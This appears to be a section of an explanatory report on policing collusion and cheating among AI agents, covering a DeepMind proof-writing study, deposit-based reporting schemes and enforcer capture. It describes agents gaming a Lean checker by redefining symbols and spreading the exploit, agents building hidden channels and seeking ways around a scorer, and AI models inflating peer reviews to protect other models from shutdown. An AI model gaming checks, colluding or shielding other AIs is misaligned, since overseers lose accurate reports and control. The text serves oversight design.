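In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market, software detected and punished violations. In a Google DeepMind study from September 2026, the agents detected violations themselves but had no power to punish them. As Kumari (2026) reports in *Can AI agents police each other?*, the researchers gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The researchers told them that proofs had to be genuine and that the system would reject attempts to get around the checks.

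The checker searched each submission for banned words, compared its code with the problem and checked that Lean accepted it. It did not fully check whether the proof established the intended statement. An agent called prover-theta discovered that it could redefine mathematical symbols inside its submission. For example, redefining "greater than" to be always true makes it trivial to prove that one number is greater than another.

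The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents could read the trick. Some agents saved it in their own reference files and used it on other problems. The agents had correctly solved 37 problems before the discovery, and they then used the exploit to get proofs accepted for the remaining 34. This took 27 minutes, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

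About 9% of the agents cheated, and another 5% began cheating after first following the rules. About 24% became whistleblowers, and 62% never learned of the exploit. Competition encouraged the cheating because the first accepted proof permanently closed a problem. Honest agents kept losing problems to false proofs, and some came to treat the automatic checks as the real rules. Vaid's coding agents also copied cheats that the software had accepted.

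The whistleblowers acted without being told to. An agent called prover-beta found the trick in the library after losing a difficult problem. It warned others, filed bug reports and stopped working until someone fixed the system. Another, prover-rho, confirmed by testing that false proofs could pass, then posted a warning on the public board and filed a report before it left. Other agents argued that cheats should lose their credit and that the problems should be reopened. Several proposed a good repair, which was to check the code for redefined symbols and then compare the theorem proved with the one assigned.

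| Channel | Use in spreading the exploit | Use against it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Shared library | Showed accepted false proofs to everyone | Let agents inspect suspicious proofs |
| Private messages | Passed on the technique | Carried warnings |
| Public board | None reported | Carried a public warning and a debate |
| Feedback system | None reported | Received formal complaints |

The complaints did not get any of the falsely closed problems reopened. Agents could not remove a false proof, block a cheat or reopen a problem themselves, and nobody monitored the feedback system in real time. Whistleblowers outnumbered cheats, but one false proof was enough to close a problem. Agents that stopped work in protest may even have left the cheats with less competition.

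### The case for open channels

According to The Indian Express, DeepMind researchers argue that designers should give agents attractive communication channels that people can monitor. They expect agents without an approved channel to create hidden ones. The researchers also recommend graduated sanctions and rules that the agents help to choose.

The OpenAI incidents support the first part of this argument, because the agents had no approved channel and built one that staff took weeks to understand. In the DeepMind study, the evidence of cheating was in a library that anyone could inspect. Without the library and messages, fewer agents would have cheated, but fewer would also have discovered the cheating.

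However, nobody was reading the complaints as they arrived, so the study tested open channels rather than monitored ones. It was a case study of how agents collaborate, not a planned test of cheating, and the press accounts mention no comparison group without the channels. The study also doesn't show that an approved channel would keep agents from creating a hidden one. OpenAI's agents sought forbidden things, such as internet access and ways around the scorer. If a monitored channel had blocked these requests, the agents would still have had a reason to look for another channel.

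A company could hold new proofs back from the library until they pass a second, stricter check, while still letting messages and complaints through. Agents could still describe the trick in private messages, but false proofs would no longer reach everyone as accepted work.

Complaints also need to have an effect within minutes. At one problem every 48 seconds, a person who read the first complaint after half an hour would have been too late. Software could automatically pause acceptance when an agent submits a working example of the flaw, which prover-rho could have done. This is easier in formal mathematics than in most work, because a computer can quickly confirm that the example passes the checker. A complaint that a reviewer on the billing team was careless would take longer to assess.

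### Paying agents to report

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, propose a way to fund rewards for reporting, which they tested mainly on simulated robots. Each robot pays an honesty deposit when it joins. The first member of a plot to report it, with evidence that the manager can confirm, receives the other plotters' deposits. If *n* agents collude and each gains *G*, reporting pays at least as well as colluding when the deposit *D* satisfies

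(*n* − 1) × *D* ≥ *G*.

Suppose two billing agents would each gain 8 points from hiding a fault, and an agent that reports the plot collects the other's deposit. Each deposit must be at least 8 points for reporting to be worth as much as hiding the fault. With three plotters, 4 points each is enough, because the reporter collects two deposits. Reports must arrive before the plot does any damage, so that an agent can't profit from the plot first and collect the reward afterwards.

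To discourage lies, a reporter must put down a second deposit of the same size, which it loses if the manager rejects the report. An agent that falsely accuses *m* others stands to gain *m* × *D* and risks losing *D*. Lying therefore pays if the chance that the manager believes it is more than

1 ÷ (*m* + 1).

This is 50% for one accused agent but only 10% for nine. A scheme that gives larger rewards for exposing large plots therefore needs stricter checks on reports that accuse many agents.

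In the simulation, ten agents chose tasks from a shared pool. When two of them colluded to block the others, the share of tasks completed fell from 70.5% to 62.3%, and the reporting scheme restored it. Without deposits, the collusion rate was 100%. With randomness in the models' output turned off, the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to zero at a deposit of 1,000, ten times the reward for one task. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it fell to zero at 2,000.

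Large penalties worked less well without a reward for reporting. When Liu and colleagues removed the reward, DeepSeek's collusion rate rose again at very high deposits, reaching 53% at 4,000. Removing anonymity at a deposit of 1,000 raised DeepSeek's rate from 63% to 85%.

The formal guarantee requires much larger deposits than the simulation used. In Liu and colleagues' worst case, the deposit must be at least half the number of tasks times the profit per task. With 1,000 tasks worth up to 100 each, that could be as much as 50,000, while an honest agent earned only about 7,000 in the whole simulation. Few operators would deposit that much to join. The smaller deposits worked because these models responded to them, but other models might not.

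Reporters are also less anonymous than promised. A cryptographic signature hides the reporter among all ten agents, but usually only the colluders know about the plot, so if there are two, the one that did not report knows that the other did. Colluders could also demand deposits from each other, which a member would lose for reporting, and a small group could enforce this.

Deposits suit task-bound groups because the agent pays before it can do anything wrong. The company can keep the money even if the agent later disappears or changes its name, so the scheme doesn't require a lasting group or identity. The deposit only has to stay in place until the manager has checked the work. In practice, the agent's operator would have to provide the money.

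### Agents that refuse to join

One honest participant can sometimes break up collusion without being rewarded. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) mathematically models markets in which people compete with AI sellers. In the model, a very small number of people using simple strategies can bring down prices that the AI sellers would otherwise keep high. But if the AI sellers can tell which people have defected and adapt to them, prices can stay high however many sellers there are. This gives the company another reason to keep agents from recognising an honest participant.

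A refusal has more effect when the other agents need the refusing agent's consent. In Zeng and Rudzicz's games, one model that always refused the secret tools blocked most of the alliances the others wanted. They conclude that a group's safety depends on its mix of models and on how often each model refuses. DeepMind's whistleblowers also refused to cheat, but the agents that cheated didn't need their agreement. A company with one especially reliable agent should therefore give it a task that the others can't bypass, such as approving each release of the billing program.

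### Who can capture the enforcer

Whoever controls the sanctions can protect colluders or punish honest agents. In the Cournot experiment, anyone who could change the thresholds would decide which behaviour counted as a violation. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attach a digital fingerprint of the rules to each log entry, which makes secret changes easier to detect. To use it, an auditor needs a copy of the approved fingerprint and needs to know who was authorised to approve it.

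Liu and colleagues assume an honest manager, on the grounds that a dishonest one could harm the system without any help from the robots. However, their design gives the manager a reason to be dishonest, because it decides whether a report is valid and receives the reporter's deposit if it rejects the report. The automatic contracts that hold the money prevent the manager from withholding a reward once it has accepted a report, but not from rejecting a true one. Sending forfeited deposits to a third party would remove this incentive.

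An AI enforcer may also side with the agents it supervises. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that researchers at two Californian universities tested seven leading models. The results suggest that an AI manager may inflate another agent's performance review if it thinks a bad one could get that agent shut down. A company that deletes every agent with a poor review might therefore get less honest reviews. The company could instead have the reviewer report specific faults and let someone else decide the consequences.

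A simple program like the Oracle can't be persuaded or feel loyalty, but agents can learn its thresholds and stay just below them. Idowu and colleagues recommend separating overseers from operators, rotating the overseers and using random audits. These measures don't fully solve the problem, because the overseers need oversight too. In practice, the chain of oversight has to end with people who can stop the agents and who answer to someone outside the team that profits from them.

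### Whether agents should exclude one another

Letting agents vote to exclude one another could help remove a minority of cheats, but it could also let a majority of wrongdoers exclude the rest. DeepMind's whistleblowers could identify cheats but not remove them. If only agents that knew of the exploit had voted on exclusion, the 24 whistleblowers would have outvoted the 14 cheats. But in OpenAI's July incident, more than 90% of the agents active on the board in the busiest period joined the attack, and under the same rule they could have excluded the few that held back. Requiring a majority of all members would not fix this, because OpenAI's attackers could still have won, while DeepMind's 24 whistleblowers would have been too few among 100 agents.

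Letting agents pause disputed work would be safer than letting them remove each other. In the DeepMind study, one agent with a reproducible example of the flaw could have paused work on the problem and kept the false proof out of the library. A dishonest agent could also use a pause to block good work, so the pause should expire unless someone outside the group confirms it. If an agent keeps raising false alarms, the company could take away its power to pause work without removing it from the group.

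The company's identity service or a person should decide whether to exclude an agent, since either can consider evidence from several tasks. This also protects an honest reporter from a hostile majority. Even if the exclusion holds, it may not change the other agents. *Sticky Collusion* showed that removing one partner does not end unverified approvals while the reward for them or the remaining agent's memory remains. In DeepMind's case, excluding prover-theta after its trick reached the library would have left the faulty checker in place and the instructions for exploiting it available to every other agent.
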